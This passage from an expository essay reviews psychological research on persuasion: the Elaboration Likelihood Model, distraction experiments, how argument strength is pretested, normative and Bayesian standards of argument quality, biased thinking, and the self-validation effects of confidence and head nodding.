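The effect does not always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* also compared three arguments with nine, and gave students a more tangible stake by letting them vote on the questions in their final examination. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, so careful readers may have had little reason to prefer nine to three. But readers who merely counted the arguments should still have preferred nine, which should have raised the overall average for the longer message. One null result does not refute the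 1984 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that people automatically count the arguments in a long message.

### Distracting the audience

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen. As the distraction increased, students agreed more with weak arguments and less with strong ones.

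The researchers think distraction disrupts the thoughts a listener would otherwise have had. An undistracted listener will usually think of objections to a weak argument, so distraction makes the argument more persuasive by interrupting them. A strong argument mostly prompts favourable thoughts, so distraction makes it less persuasive.

Petty, Wells and Brock compared this explanation with effort justification, the idea that people value a message more when they have to work hard to follow it, because otherwise the work would seem wasted. If that were right, distraction would make a message more persuasive whether its arguments were strong or weak. But distraction reduced agreement with strong arguments, which counts against effort justification.

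Features of the message itself can also interrupt people's thinking. Petty and colleagues describe another 1981 experiment, in which Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker tested rhetorical questions. The questions led students with little at stake to think more about the message, but disrupted the thinking of students who had a stake and would have been thinking about it anyway.

### Where distraction interferes

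Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, tried to find the step at which distraction does its damage. They started from a standard formula for how people arrive at an attitude towards an action:

attitude = sum of (likelihood of each outcome × desirability of that outcome)

Suppose a student thinks it quite likely (8 out of 10) that an exam would raise graduates' salaries, and rates that outcome +4. The student is also nearly certain (9 out of 10) that the exam would mean more work, and rates that −3. Multiplying each likelihood by its rating and adding the results gives 32 − 27 = 5, so the student leans slightly in favour. Distraction could prevent the student from judging the outcomes or from combining the judgments.

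In their first experiment, they tried to alter the moods of 83 students by having them write to a friend about something that had made them extremely happy or extremely angry, and drink either Coke or bitter tonic water. The students then read a newsletter with four strong or four weak arguments for comprehensive exams, while a recording of coffee-shop noise played quietly. For the distracted students, the recording also included a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student. Everyone had five minutes and could go through the newsletter only once.

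Albarracin and Wyer repeated the procedure with 164 students but allowed ten minutes for reading. The table shows how much strong arguments raised attitudes compared with weak ones, and how much a good mood raised them compared with a bad one. Students rated their attitudes on scales from −5 to 5.

| What varied | Low distraction | High distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Argument strength, five minutes | 2.61 | 0.62 |
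| Mood, five minutes | −0.73 | 1.79 |
| Argument strength, ten minutes | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Mood, ten minutes | −0.28 | 1.16 |

When students had five minutes to read, distraction reduced the effect of argument strength on their attitudes by about three-quarters. But they could still judge the arguments one by one. Strong arguments raised their estimates of how likely the promised outcomes were by about 2.1 points out of 10, with or without the loud conversation. Distracted students seem to have understood and assessed the individual claims but failed to combine them. This differs from the 1976 explanation, in which distraction stops people from thinking of objections. Albarracin and Wyer found no sign that distraction made students more willing to believe the newsletter's claims.

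The distracted students relied on how they felt. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, mood shaped their attitude to the exam, which then shaped their beliefs about its effects. If so, some of the reasons a distracted person gives for a view may result from holding it. The evidence for this order is fairly weak, because students reported everything in one questionnaire. When the distracted students had ten minutes to read, a model in which beliefs shaped attitudes fitted their answers about equally well.

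Albarracin and Wyer conclude that the extra time eliminated the effect of distraction on how students used the arguments. A more cautious reading is warranted because the gap closed largely through undistracted students responding less to the newsletter. Between the two experiments, the effect of argument strength fell from 2.61 to 1.05 among these students, while it rose from 0.62 to 1.10 among distracted students. According to Albarracin and Wyer, the undistracted students probably used the time to draw on what they already knew about exams. A separate group of students had listed their thoughts about the exams, and the seven most common, such as the extra work, were all unfavourable.

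### Thinking harder and reasoning well

The involvement and distraction experiments provide evidence that giving people more reason to think about a message, or fewer obstacles to doing so, usually makes the strength of its arguments affect them more.

The extra thinking may not be good reasoning. In the exam study, involved students who heard strong arguments liked the exam almost equally whether the source was the Carnegie Commission (0.64) or a high-school class (0.61). Psychologists usually take this as a sign that the students were judging the arguments on their merits. But the strong arguments relied on statistics, and a careful reasoner who couldn't check the figures might well have trusted them less when they came from the high-school class. Even if the less involved students gave the source too much weight and the arguments too little, the involved students may not have got the balance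 right either.

The razor study raises a similar problem. The Edge razor was fictional, and so were the comparison tests in which it gave twice as many close shaves. Involved students who read about those tests still liked the razor at least as much as the uninvolved students did. They could see that a close shave is a better reason to buy a razor than its colour, but nothing in the advertisement allowed them to discover that the test results were false.

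Knowing a lot about a topic may not prevent biased thinking about it. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation in Purdue University's library, reports two experiments in which strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when the outcome mattered more to the students. It also argues that a personal stake should lead to unbiased thinking only when people know little about the subject. People who know a lot may know enough to defend the view they already hold.

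### Distraction and bypassing reason

Distraction is the experimental change that comes closest to what philosophers mean by bypassing reason. Telling students that an exam is ten years away lowers their motivation by giving them a fact, which may be a good reason to save their attention for something else. A loud conversation gives them no such reason and interferes with their ability to weigh the arguments, as a salesperson might by chatting while a customer tries to read a contract.

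Even so, distraction does not always make people easier to persuade. In the 1976 experiments, it made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive. The chatty salesperson gains from distracting the customer if the contract is a bad deal, but loses if it is a good one that the customer would have accepted after reading it. A patient who hears sound medical advice in a noisy ward may fail to appreciate it and refuse a treatment they would otherwise have chosen. The distraction has then kept good reasons from influencing the patient, although nobody has persuaded them of anything.

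Given the 1976 result, we can also examine a persuader's methods by asking whether the message would work better or worse if the audience had more chance to think. An advertiser whose sales depend on hurried readers has an interest in keeping them hurried. That dependence is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether the advertiser is manipulating anyone. People who think at length may also reject a sound message because they are attached to the opposite view.

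When people process a message less carefully, very different kinds of influence can affect their attitudes. A student who defers to the Carnegie Commission may be responding to a reason, whereas tasting a bitter drink gives a student no reason to oppose an exam. The case for saying that something has bypassed reason is much stronger when mood affects a distracted student's attitude to the exam. Even then, Albarracin and Wyer suspect that people are making a mistake about evidence, because they can't tell where a feeling comes from and take it for a reaction to the proposal. Five more minutes of reading did not reliably prevent that mistake in distracted students, since a good mood still raised their attitudes by 1.16 points.

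## What makes an argument strong in these experiments

In most experiments on involvement and distraction, an argument counts as strong because a test group reacted favorably to it, and the researchers don't have to check whether it supports its conclusion. So whether people who respond to strong arguments are reasoning well depends on what made the test group react favorably.

### How the pretest works

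Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Methodological Factors in the ELM*, explain how they measure the main concepts of their theory, including argument quality. Their pretest works roughly like this:

1. The researchers gather a large set of arguments for one position, such as requiring a comprehensive exam.
2. They ask a test group to think about the arguments and list the thoughts that come to mind.
3. They count how many of these thoughts are favourable and how many are unfavourable.
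4. Arguments that drew mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and arguments that drew mostly unfavourable ones go into the weak message.

Suppose an argument prompts 30 thoughts for or against the exam. It counts as strong if 24 of them are favourable and weak if only 9 are, without anyone having to explain the difference.

Before the 1981 exam study, Petty and colleagues also checked that test readers found the strong and weak messages equally easy to follow, so that differences in clarity could not explain the results. Students in the main experiment then rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5. The students clearly noticed a difference, but their ratings, too, only measure how people react to the arguments.

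A pretest also doesn't show whether the arguments are true. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo write that experimenters can choose topics for which they can construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information".

### Partly true by construction

The pretest builds some of the result into the experiment. A strong argument is defined as one that draws mostly favourable thoughts from people who think about it. According to the ELM, favourable thoughts move careful readers towards the position in the message. Strong arguments should therefore persuade careful readers, whatever the arguments contain.

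Van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken (2002), in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, quote O'Keefe's 1990 complaint that reporting that strong arguments work better when people think hard is rather like reporting that bachelors have turned out to be unmarried. If an experiment failed to find the effect, researchers would conclude that the arguments had not really differed in strength, or the readers in how much they thought, so no result could count against the prediction.

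O'Keefe is right about careful readers, but the ELM also makes a prediction about everyone else. People in the test group think about the arguments because the researchers tell them to. Their responses don't show how other people will react when they expect the exam in ten years or read about it next to a loud conversation. So the pretest didn't guarantee that argument strength would matter less to the students without a stake in the 1981 exam study.

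Petty and Cacioppo admit that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". They defend this by saying they never needed a theory of those qualities. Petty and Duane Wegener later made the same defence. In a passage quoted in O'Keefe's *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010), they say that researchers have varied argument quality "primarily as a methodological tool" to find out whether something else makes people scrutinise a message more or less. Similarly, a teacher can check whether pupils have read a novel by asking about the plot, without having a theory of good plots. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, criticises researchers for treating argument quality as an expedient tool instead of a meaningful concept.

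The defence succeeds as long as researchers draw conclusions only about how much people think. Petty and Cacioppo sometimes go further, as when they define relatively objective elaboration and say it lets people see the strengths of cogent arguments and the flaws in specious ones. A pretest can't show which arguments are cogent or specious in that sense. If the test group and later participants share a blind spot, an argument that exploits it will count as strong, and the participants' approval of it will look like objective thinking.

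In his essay on argumentation studies, O'Keefe therefore called for a standard of argument quality that does not depend on a message's effects. He thought the strong exam messages plainly looked better than the weak ones, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources, and that they most likely succeeded because they really were better arguments. But without a separate standard, nobody could conclude this from the experiments.

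### Promising people what they want

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had already divided argument quality into two parts, which are how likely the audience thinks a proposal is to lead to some outcome and how much the audience would welcome that outcome. They call these "argument strength" and "argument valence", but "likelihood" and "desirability" are harder to confuse with pretested strength. If someone argues that studying harder raises grades, a listener can doubt that it does or not care about grades.

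Areni and Lutz asked participants to judge how desirable and how likely the outcomes promised in Petty and Cacioppo's arguments were. Participants rated the outcomes in the strong arguments as more desirable than those in the weak ones, but no more likely. Areni and Lutz concluded that the ELM experiments had varied only desirability.

O'Keefe came to a similar view in his 2010 paper. A typical strong argument is that the exam would give graduates better job opportunities and higher starting salaries, while a typical weak one is that enrolment at the university would increase. Students hardly need to analyse the reasoning to prefer the first. O'Keefe sees this as one case of a much wider pattern, that messages persuade better when they promise outcomes the audience values more. Americans respond better to a watch advertisement that offers to help them stand out, and Chinese audiences respond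 better to one that offers to help them fit in. People who think mainly about the near future respond better to a message about diabetes screening if it presents the benefits as coming soon and the drawbacks as coming later. O'Keefe calls the pattern perhaps the best-supported generalisation in persuasion research. Researchers have paid less attention to how much the likelihood of the promised outcome matters.

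Some weak arguments are hardly arguments for the proposal. One of the nine in Petty and Cacioppo's exam material claims that the exam would increase students' anxiety. In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined weak arguments from published studies. Some named less attractive consequences than their strong counterparts, some named consequences irrelevant to the participants, and some named undesirable consequences and so worked as counterarguments. A student who turns against the exam after reading about the anxiety has understood the message and may be reacting sensibly, but has not had to detect a flaw in anyone's reasoning.

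Preferring the argument about salaries can be rational, because if two outcomes are equally likely, the more desirable one is the better reason for a policy. In slides published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), Petty says that people at the high-thinking end of the continuum ask both whether information is relevant and valid for judging the merits of a proposal and how favourable the consequences are "for me". If the strong message in an experiment simply promises more, we can't tell from the results whether careful readers ask about validity or only about what they stand to gain. Someone reasoning well about a rule for a whole university would normally consider its effects on other people too.

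### Testing the arguments against an independent standard

Argumentation scholars use various standards that don't depend on a message's effects. A common one is that an argument's reasons should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Hoffmann and Catrambone expand this into eight criteria for identifying bad arguments. They think people can identify bad arguments objectively, even if good ones are harder to define. Other scholars sort arguments into types and list critical questions for each type. For an appeal to an expert, the philosopher Douglas Walton's requirements include that the claim falls within the expert's field and that the expert can point to evidence if asked.

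Van Enschot and colleagues used a method of this second sort on all 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identified each argument's type and answered the questions that go with it. One strong argument cites a five-year study at Duke University, where average grades rose by 31 per cent after the exam was introduced, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without it. The judges saw no reason to doubt the rise, but thought that something other than harder work and better teaching might explain it, such as students no longer spending time on irrelevant subjects. A stricter judge might have doubted the rise too, since a 31 per cent increase on the usual American four-point scale would take an average from 2.9 to 3.8. Generous marking seems a more likely cause of such a large increase than better learning.

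The table shows how the judges' answers divided, as percentages. A positive answer means that the argument holds up on that question.

| Judges' answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all questions | 89.7 | 71.4 |
| Positive, about likelihood | 54.8 | 35.3 |
| Positive, about desirability | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Negative, all questions | 3.1 | 25.3 |
| Negative, about likelihood | 3.0 | 14.6 |
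| Negative, about desirability | 0.0 | 10.7 |

By this standard the strong arguments are better, as O'Keefe had supposed, though the weak ones still received positive answers to most of the questions. More than half of the negative answers about the weak arguments concerned likelihood, on which the participants in Areni and Lutz's experiment had seen no difference between strong and weak arguments. Van Enschot and colleagues suggest that those participants missed flaws that were there.

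They tested this with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands. The students read a proposal for an oral final exam, either at their own university the next year or at the University of Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised the same three benefits, so the desirability of the outcomes stayed constant, but half the students read arguments with flaws that made the benefits less likely:

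- A university with the exam had seen its grades rise by 34 per cent, but in the same period it had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials.
- The claim that the exam improves teachers came from a teacher at Ghent University instead of the Ministry of Education.
- The evidence for higher starting salaries came from a single hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

The flaws made no significant difference to attitudes, even among students who might have to take the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned any of the flaws. Van Enschot and colleagues conclude that people don't see weaknesses of this kind even when a subject matters to them.

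That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. With 15 students in each group, only a very large effect was likely to show up. The attempt to raise involvement also barely worked. Students who read about their own university reported feeling more involved, but the difference (t = 1.82) is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. The count of thoughts is better evidence, because two out of 302 is very few for flaws the researchers meant to be easy to spot, but some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down.

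The same three researchers, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, later separated the two parts of quality more fully in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*. They independently varied the support for an outcome's desirability and the support for its likelihood, along with involvement. Texts were more persuasive when their arguments for desirability were strong than when they were weak.

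### What untrained readers notice

People do better when researchers show them one argument at a time. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) asked 235 people with no training in argumentation theory how far they accepted 30 claims that some consequence was desirable. The researchers supported each claim with an analogy, an authority or a further consequence, and varied whether the argument broke a rule for its type, such as an appeal to authority that cited an expert on the wrong subject. Participants responded to most of the violations, and Hoeken and colleagues judge their performance fairly adequate.

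Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed people to find the standards behind such judgments. They asked participants why one argument was stronger than another, then had them rank a list of arguments and explain the order. The arguments were of five types, including arguments from authority, analogy and cause to effect. Participants used general criteria that also appear in informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday language. Similarly, *Fallacies and biases* cites research from 2009 which found that ordinary people's ideas of what is reasonable in a discussion are very close to the theoretical ones.

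These studies don't necessarily conflict with the Nijmegen experiment. An interviewer who asks why one argument beats another is practically telling people to look for flaws, while someone reading about a proposed exam has other things to think about, such as whether they would pass. The 2012 study also concerned claims about whether an outcome is desirable, whereas the flaws in the Nijmegen texts concerned whether the outcome would happen. Most people probably have reasonable standards for arguments but apply them more readily to the value of an outcome than to the evidence that it will occur.

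### Measuring an argument by how much it should change a belief

Critical questions help find flaws in an argument but don't measure how much each flaw matters. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford offered a way to do that in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They treat an argument as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief given new evidence. On their account, an argument is strong if it should change a reasonable person's degree of belief by a lot. This approach explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in quality. "Nobody has found that this drug is harmful, so it is safe" is a poor argument after one small trial but a good one after fifty careful trials.

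The rule needs three numbers. One is how probable the claim seemed beforehand. The others are how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false:

new belief = (prior × chance of evidence if true) ÷ [(prior × chance of evidence if true) + ((1 − prior) × chance of evidence if false)]

Take a student who thinks there is an even chance (0.5) that a final exam improves learning, and who then hears that grades rose sharply at a university that introduced one. Suppose that such a rise would have a probability of 0.8 if the exam improves learning and 0.2 if it doesn't. The student's belief should rise to 80 per cent:

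(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2)] = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Now add the flaw from the Nijmegen text. If the university replaced its lectures with tutorials at the same time, grades might well have risen anyway. Suppose that the probability of the rise is now 0.9 if the exam improves learning and 0.6 if it doesn't:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6)] = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The tutorials cut the justified increase in belief from 30 points to 10, because the ratio between the two chances fell from 4 to 1.5. A student who is equally impressed whether or not there are tutorials has mistakenly ignored this 20-point difference.

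Information about the source is part of the same calculation. If the figures come from a high-school class that may have copied them wrongly, a report of rising grades becomes more likely even if the exam has no effect, so the argument is somewhat weaker.

Bayes' rule deals only with belief, but the student's attitude to the exam also depends on how much they want the outcome. In the formula that Albarracin and Wyer used, each outcome contributes its likelihood multiplied by its desirability. If the student values better learning at +4, the argument without the flaw contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the flawed one 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the argument instead promises higher enrolment, which the student values at only +1, it contributes just 0.8 even at a likelihood of 0.8. With these numbers, changing the promised outcome lowers the contribution three times as much as adding a serious flaw to the evidence.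 That may partly explain why Petty and Cacioppo's messages produced such clear effects and the Nijmegen ones produced none.

### A fallacy that would pass the pretest

In the exam material, which is the set that researchers have examined most closely, pretested strength and normative quality overlap a good deal. The judges gave the weak arguments about eight times as many negative answers as the strong ones. But the overlap depends on what the test group can see, and on what it wants. Consider this argument for the exam, with an invented figure:

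> Graduates of universities that require a comprehensive exam earn $6,000 a year more in their first jobs than other graduates. If our university introduces the exam, our graduates will earn $6,000 more too.

Even if the figure is accurate, the argument is fallacious because it treats a difference between two groups of universities as an effect of the exam. Selective universities might be more likely to require an exam, and their graduates would have earned more anyway. If the pay gap has a 90 per cent chance of appearing when the exam raises salaries and an 80 per cent chance when it doesn't, a student who was 50 per cent sure that the exam raises salaries should become only about 53 per cent sure after learning of the gap.

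The argument would probably still pass a pretest with undergraduates. It describes a benefit they want and gives a precise figure, and the Nijmegen students almost never mentioned flaws of this kind. Economists might well reject it, since a pretest measures how strong an argument seems to a particular audience.

The pretest can also classify a good argument as weak. A serious reason to introduce the exam is that, if it measured learning accurately, it would stop the university from awarding degrees to students who had not learned their subject. But a test group of students who might fail the exam could easily list more objections than favourable thoughts, and the argument would then go into the weak message.

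A campaigner who tests several messages and keeps the one that prompts the most favourable thoughts is in effect running the same pretest. This will tend to select sound arguments if the audience can tell good evidence from bad, but otherwise the campaigner may well end up with the $6,000 argument. A student who thinks hard about that argument, imagines paying off a loan sooner and comes to favour the exam has taken the central route. The campaigner has engaged the student's reasoning and, if aware of the flaw in the argument, has also exploited a gap in that reasoning.

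## How bias and confidence shape careful thinking

Careful readers can reach wrong conclusions even when the arguments are sound. A mood or an earlier belief can bias the thoughts a message prompts, and something as irrelevant as a head movement can change how much people trust those thoughts. Psychologists study both effects mainly by asking people to write down their thoughts.

### Asking people to list their thoughts

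Once participants have listed their thoughts about a message, judges or the participants themselves mark each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the proposal. One simple summary is:

thought balance = (favourable − unfavourable) ÷ (favourable + unfavourable)

Someone who lists five favourable thoughts and one unfavourable thought scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

The number of relevant thoughts indicates how much people considered the issue, and the balance of favorable and unfavorable thoughts indicates which way their thinking went. If that balance also predicts attitudes closely, the attitudes probably rest on the thoughts. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, used these measures to study why a confident voice persuades. Speakers sounded more confident when their voices fell at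 the ends of sentences than when they rose. Among listeners who were thinking a moderate amount, a falling voice increased the share of thoughts about the message, the link between thoughts and attitudes, and the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. These listeners seem to have paid more attention to the message, not merely deferred to a confident voice.

Thought lists can also help distinguish a cue from a bias. Suppose an expert source raises attitudes by 1.2 points. If people list the same thoughts whoever the source is, the source probably worked as a cue. But suppose the expert also raises the thought balance by 0.4, and each extra 0.1 of balance goes with another 0.2 points of attitude. Thoughts then account for 0.8 of the 1.2 points, and something else accounts for the other 0.4.

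This calculation, called mediation analysis, rests on weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because researchers randomly assign the source but not the readers' thoughts. Some readers may like a proposal first and then write down thoughts that justify it. Others write very little, as in the razor study.

### Thinking hard in one direction

Relatively objective elaboration, like that of the couple comparing mortgages, should produce a different pattern of attitudes from relatively biased elaboration, like that of the parents judging their own children. Suppose people rate a proposal 7 after strong arguments and 4 after weak ones. Extra time for objective thought might change these ratings to 8 and 3, because people notice more merits in the strong arguments and more flaws in the weak ones. A bias in favour of the proposal might raise both ratings, to 8 and 5.

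According to Petty and Briñol, the position a message takes is one of the most powerful sources of bias. People tend to think favourably about messages that agree with their attitudes, values or identity, and unfavourably about messages that conflict with them. But people who feel that someone is trying to restrict their freedom may argue against a position they would otherwise have liked, a response psychologists call reactance.

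*Biased Systematic Processing* (2016), an article on how citizens judge politicians' messages, cites research in which even politically sophisticated people looked for evidence that confirmed their views and were critical of opposing arguments.

In Chaiken and Maheswaran's XT-100 study, the source biased careful readers' thoughts about a mixed description of the answering machine. Participants who thought their opinions unimportant also liked the machine more when the description came from *Consumer Reports*, but the source did not affect their thoughts about the message. Measuring attitudes alone would not have revealed this difference, because the source shifted both groups' attitudes in the same direction.

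This bias did not appear when the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, probably because readers had less to interpret. Biased elaboration is therefore most likely to matter when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in politics and medicine.

Moods can affect careful thinking too. Briñol and Petty (2009), in *Persuasion: Insights from the Self-Validation Hypothesis*, cite a 2000 study by DeSteno and colleagues as evidence that happy people think good consequences are more likely than sad people do. If so, a cheerful student who thinks carefully about the exam may overestimate the chance that it will raise salaries.

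*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports an experiment that put college students in a happy or sad mood and gave them a message with strong, weak or ambiguous arguments from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students', and it also biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. Sadness may have made students work harder to understand an unclear message, which would have made the source's credibility more useful as a hint about how to read it.

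Mood does not always bias people who are paying attention. In Albarracin and Wyer's experiments, a good mood made students like the exam more when coffee-shop noise distracted them, but had no such effect on undistracted students.

### When prior knowledge is a good reason

"Bias" can be reasonable. It is sensible to trust *Consumer Reports* more than a shop's pamphlet about whether an answering machine is easy to use, because a magazine that tests products has probably tried the machine, while a shop wants to sell it. The XT-100 experiment therefore shows that the source influenced careful readers' thoughts, but not that it influenced them too much.

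Bayes' rule can help to say how much is too much. In its odds form, a person starts with the odds that a claim is true. For each independent piece of evidence, they multiply those odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks the XT-100 is equally likely to be good or bad, which gives odds of 1. A favourable report from the magazine is twice as likely if the machine is good. The detailed points in the report are so mixed that, taken alone, they favour neither side:

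1 × 2 × 1 = 2, or a 67 per cent chance that the machine is good

Now suppose that the magazine's name makes the mixed points look better than they are, so that the reader treats them as further evidence for the machine:

1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or an 80 per cent chance

The extra 13 percentage points come from counting the magazine's reputation twice. Readers in the XT-100 study may have made a similar mistake, since the source changed their attitudes both directly and through their thoughts. But the same result could occur if readers correctly saw that a vague claim is stronger evidence when it comes from a magazine that has tested the machine. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how accurate each source's claims usually are and how much weight readers gave them.

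A different check is to show people two studies that use the same method but reach opposite results. If people praise the method only when they like the result, they may be biased. Even this check can mislead, because someone with good evidence that smoking causes cancer is right to look harder for mistakes in a study that finds it harmless. No prior belief, however, can justify becoming more confident whatever the study finds. Before seeing the result, a consistent reasoner's beliefs must satisfy this equation:

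present belief = (chance of a favourable result × belief after it) + (chance of an unfavourable result × belief after it)

Suppose a voter is 70 per cent sure that a tax will work and thinks a new study is equally likely to come out for or against it. If a favourable result would make the voter 80 per cent sure, an unfavourable one should leave them 60 per cent sure, since the average of 80 and 60 is 70. A voter who would instead dismiss the unfavourable study and become 75 per cent sure is reasoning badly, whether or not 70 per cent was the right starting point.

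The source of a bias also matters. A magazine's record of accurate tests is evidence about the machines it recommends, but wanting to get along with a discussion partner is not evidence about election coverage. Feelings are harder to classify. Sadness can be a reason to praise a film that was meant to be sad, but sadness left over from that film is not a reason to oppose an exam.

People may also rely more on their existing views when they feel sure of them. In *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags*, researchers varied people's confidence in their attitudes before an online search for health information. Confident participants tended to choose blog posts that agreed with them and rate those posts favourably. The researchers had expected confidence to affect the whole search, but found the effect only when people were choosing and judging posts.

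### Trusting one's own thoughts

Petty, Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed in 2002 that a thought has little effect on a person's attitude unless the person is confident in the thought, an idea they called the self-validation hypothesis. Two students may both think that the exam would raise salaries, but one is sure of it and the other suspects wishful thinking. The first student's attitude should change more. The hypothesis is about metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts.

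A simple calculation shows what the hypothesis predicts. Suppose that a listener's thoughts add up to +6 after strong arguments and −6 after weak ones, and that confidence determines how much of that total reaches the attitude:

| Confidence in thoughts | After strong arguments | After weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.8) | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| Low (0.3) | +1.8 | −1.8 |

More confidence means more agreement when thoughts are favourable and less agreement when they are unfavourable.

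In one of the 2002 experiments that Briñol and Petty describe in their 2009 review, students read a message about a campus issue, listed their thoughts, and reported their attitudes and their confidence in those thoughts. Thoughts predicted attitudes better among the more confident students. That fits the hypothesis, but the more confident students may also have known more about the issue, which could explain why their thoughts predicted their attitudes better.

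Petty and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing students' confidence directly. Students read strong or weak arguments for a new exam policy, then recalled occasions when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Recalling confidence made students surer of their thoughts about the exam, even though the memories were about other matters. It also increased agreement with the strong arguments and reduced agreement with the weak ones.

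In another experiment, students at Ohio State University listed their thoughts about an exam proposal. After a supposed comparison with other students' thoughts, a computer told half of them that their thoughts were similar and would be used in future research, and told the rest that theirs were too different. Students in the first group had more confidence in their thoughts, and their attitudes followed those thoughts more closely. The effect appeared mainly among people who enjoy complex thinking. This effect is less clearly irrational than that of the memories, because agreement from many other students can be evidence that a thought is sound.

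### Nodding and shaking

In 1980, Gary Wells and Petty had 72 people listen to a simulated radio broadcast while nodding, shaking their heads, or following no instructions about movement. The participants believed they were testing headphones. Those who nodded agreed with the broadcast more than those who shook their heads. The obvious explanation is that nodding goes with saying yes, so it makes people feel or think more favourably about whatever they hear.

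Briñol and Petty tested another idea in 2003. When other people nod as we speak, we become more confident in what we are saying, so our own nodding might make us more confident in what we are thinking.

In their first experiment, people listened through headphones to an editorial arguing that students should have to carry identification cards on campus. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and some nodded while others shook their heads. The two explanations predict the same effect of nodding for strong arguments but opposite effects for weak ones. If nodding works like a yes, it should increase agreement with weak arguments too. If it makes people more confident in their thoughts, it should reduce that agreement, because most thoughts about weak arguments are objections.

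Nodding increased agreement with the strong arguments and reduced agreement with the weak ones. Head movements did not change the number or favourability of the thoughts people listed, but people who nodded had more confidence in their thoughts. In a third experiment, the difference in confidence statistically explained the effect of head movements on attitudes.

According to Macmillan's *Nod If You Agree*, a textbook figure summarising the study, people who shook their heads were unaffected by the strength of the arguments. They had listed the same kinds of thoughts as everyone else, but those thoughts had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

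A fourth experiment used people's thoughts about themselves instead of a message. Participants wrote down their best or worst qualities with either their dominant or non-dominant hand, supposedly for a study of handwriting. Writing with the non-dominant hand is difficult and looks shaky, and it made people less confident in what they had written. Among people who listed good qualities, those who used their non-dominant hand reported lower self-esteem than those who used their dominant hand. Among people who listed bad qualities, those who used their non-dominant hand reported higher self-esteem.

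### Other influences on confidence

Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, report similar results for sitting up straight, feeling happy and feeling powerful. All of these are pleasant or reassuring, so people might use their thoughts more because they feel good rather than confident. To separate these explanations, they made people angry or surprised after they had thought about a proposal. They treated anger as an unpleasant emotion that goes with confidence, and surprise as a pleasant one that goes with doubt. Participants' thoughts affected their judgments when they were angry but not when they were surprised, which suggests that confidence mattered more than feeling good.

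The result changed when participants wrote about their feelings before giving their attitudes. Surprised people then relied on their thoughts more than angry people did. Briñol and Petty conclude that people can validate a thought either because it seems correct or because they feel good about it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the same emotion can strengthen or weaken the effect of a thought. The theory makes a firm prediction only when researchers establish beforehand whether people are judging their thoughts by how correct they seem or by how good they feel about them.

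Other studies have extended the findings. Requero and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes toward hiring people with disabilities*, measured people's confidence in their thoughts in one study and changed it in another. In both, greater confidence increased persuasion when thoughts about hiring disabled people were positive and reduced it when they were negative. Horcajo and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of Overt Head Movements*, had athletes nod or shake their heads while listening to positive or negative statements they had recorded about themselves. The athletes then did a vertical jump, a squat test and a deadlift. The statements affected performance significantly more when the athletes had nodded than when they had shaken their heads.

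These are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials or outcomes. Briñol and Petty were among the researchers in both projects. An independent team could test the original finding more strictly by repeating the identification-card experiment with a large sample. Research on "power posing" gives some reason for caution about bodily influences in general. In a 2015 replication attempt by Eva Ranehill and colleagues, participants who held expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but they did not take more risks or show the hormonal changes that earlier research had reported. Head-nodding is a different technique, and the self-validation hypothesis does not depend on it, since recalled memories and false feedback from a computer produced the same pattern.

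Confidence can also grow just from having more time to think. When people think about something for longer, their attitudes often become more extreme, even if they learn nothing new. The usual explanation for this "mere thought effect" is that people come up with more thoughts that agree with their attitude. Three experiments in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* found that growing confidence in those thoughts also plays a part. With too much time, people struggled to think of anything more, and the effect reversed. Extra time to think can therefore raise or lower people's confidence without giving them a good reason for the change.

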